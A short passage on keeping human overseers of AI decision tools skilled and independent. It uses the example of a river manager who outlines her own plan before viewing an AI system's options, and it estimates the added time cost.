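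Mitchell and colleagues want organisations to rotate people through oversight work and give them ways to keep up their own skills. The river manager could outline her own plan before she opens the menu. This would give her some practice and an independent view, which matters because people agree with an AI system's decision more readily if they see it before forming their own. If an outline took 40 hours and she wrote one for every fifth decision, the practice would add an average of eight hours per decision.
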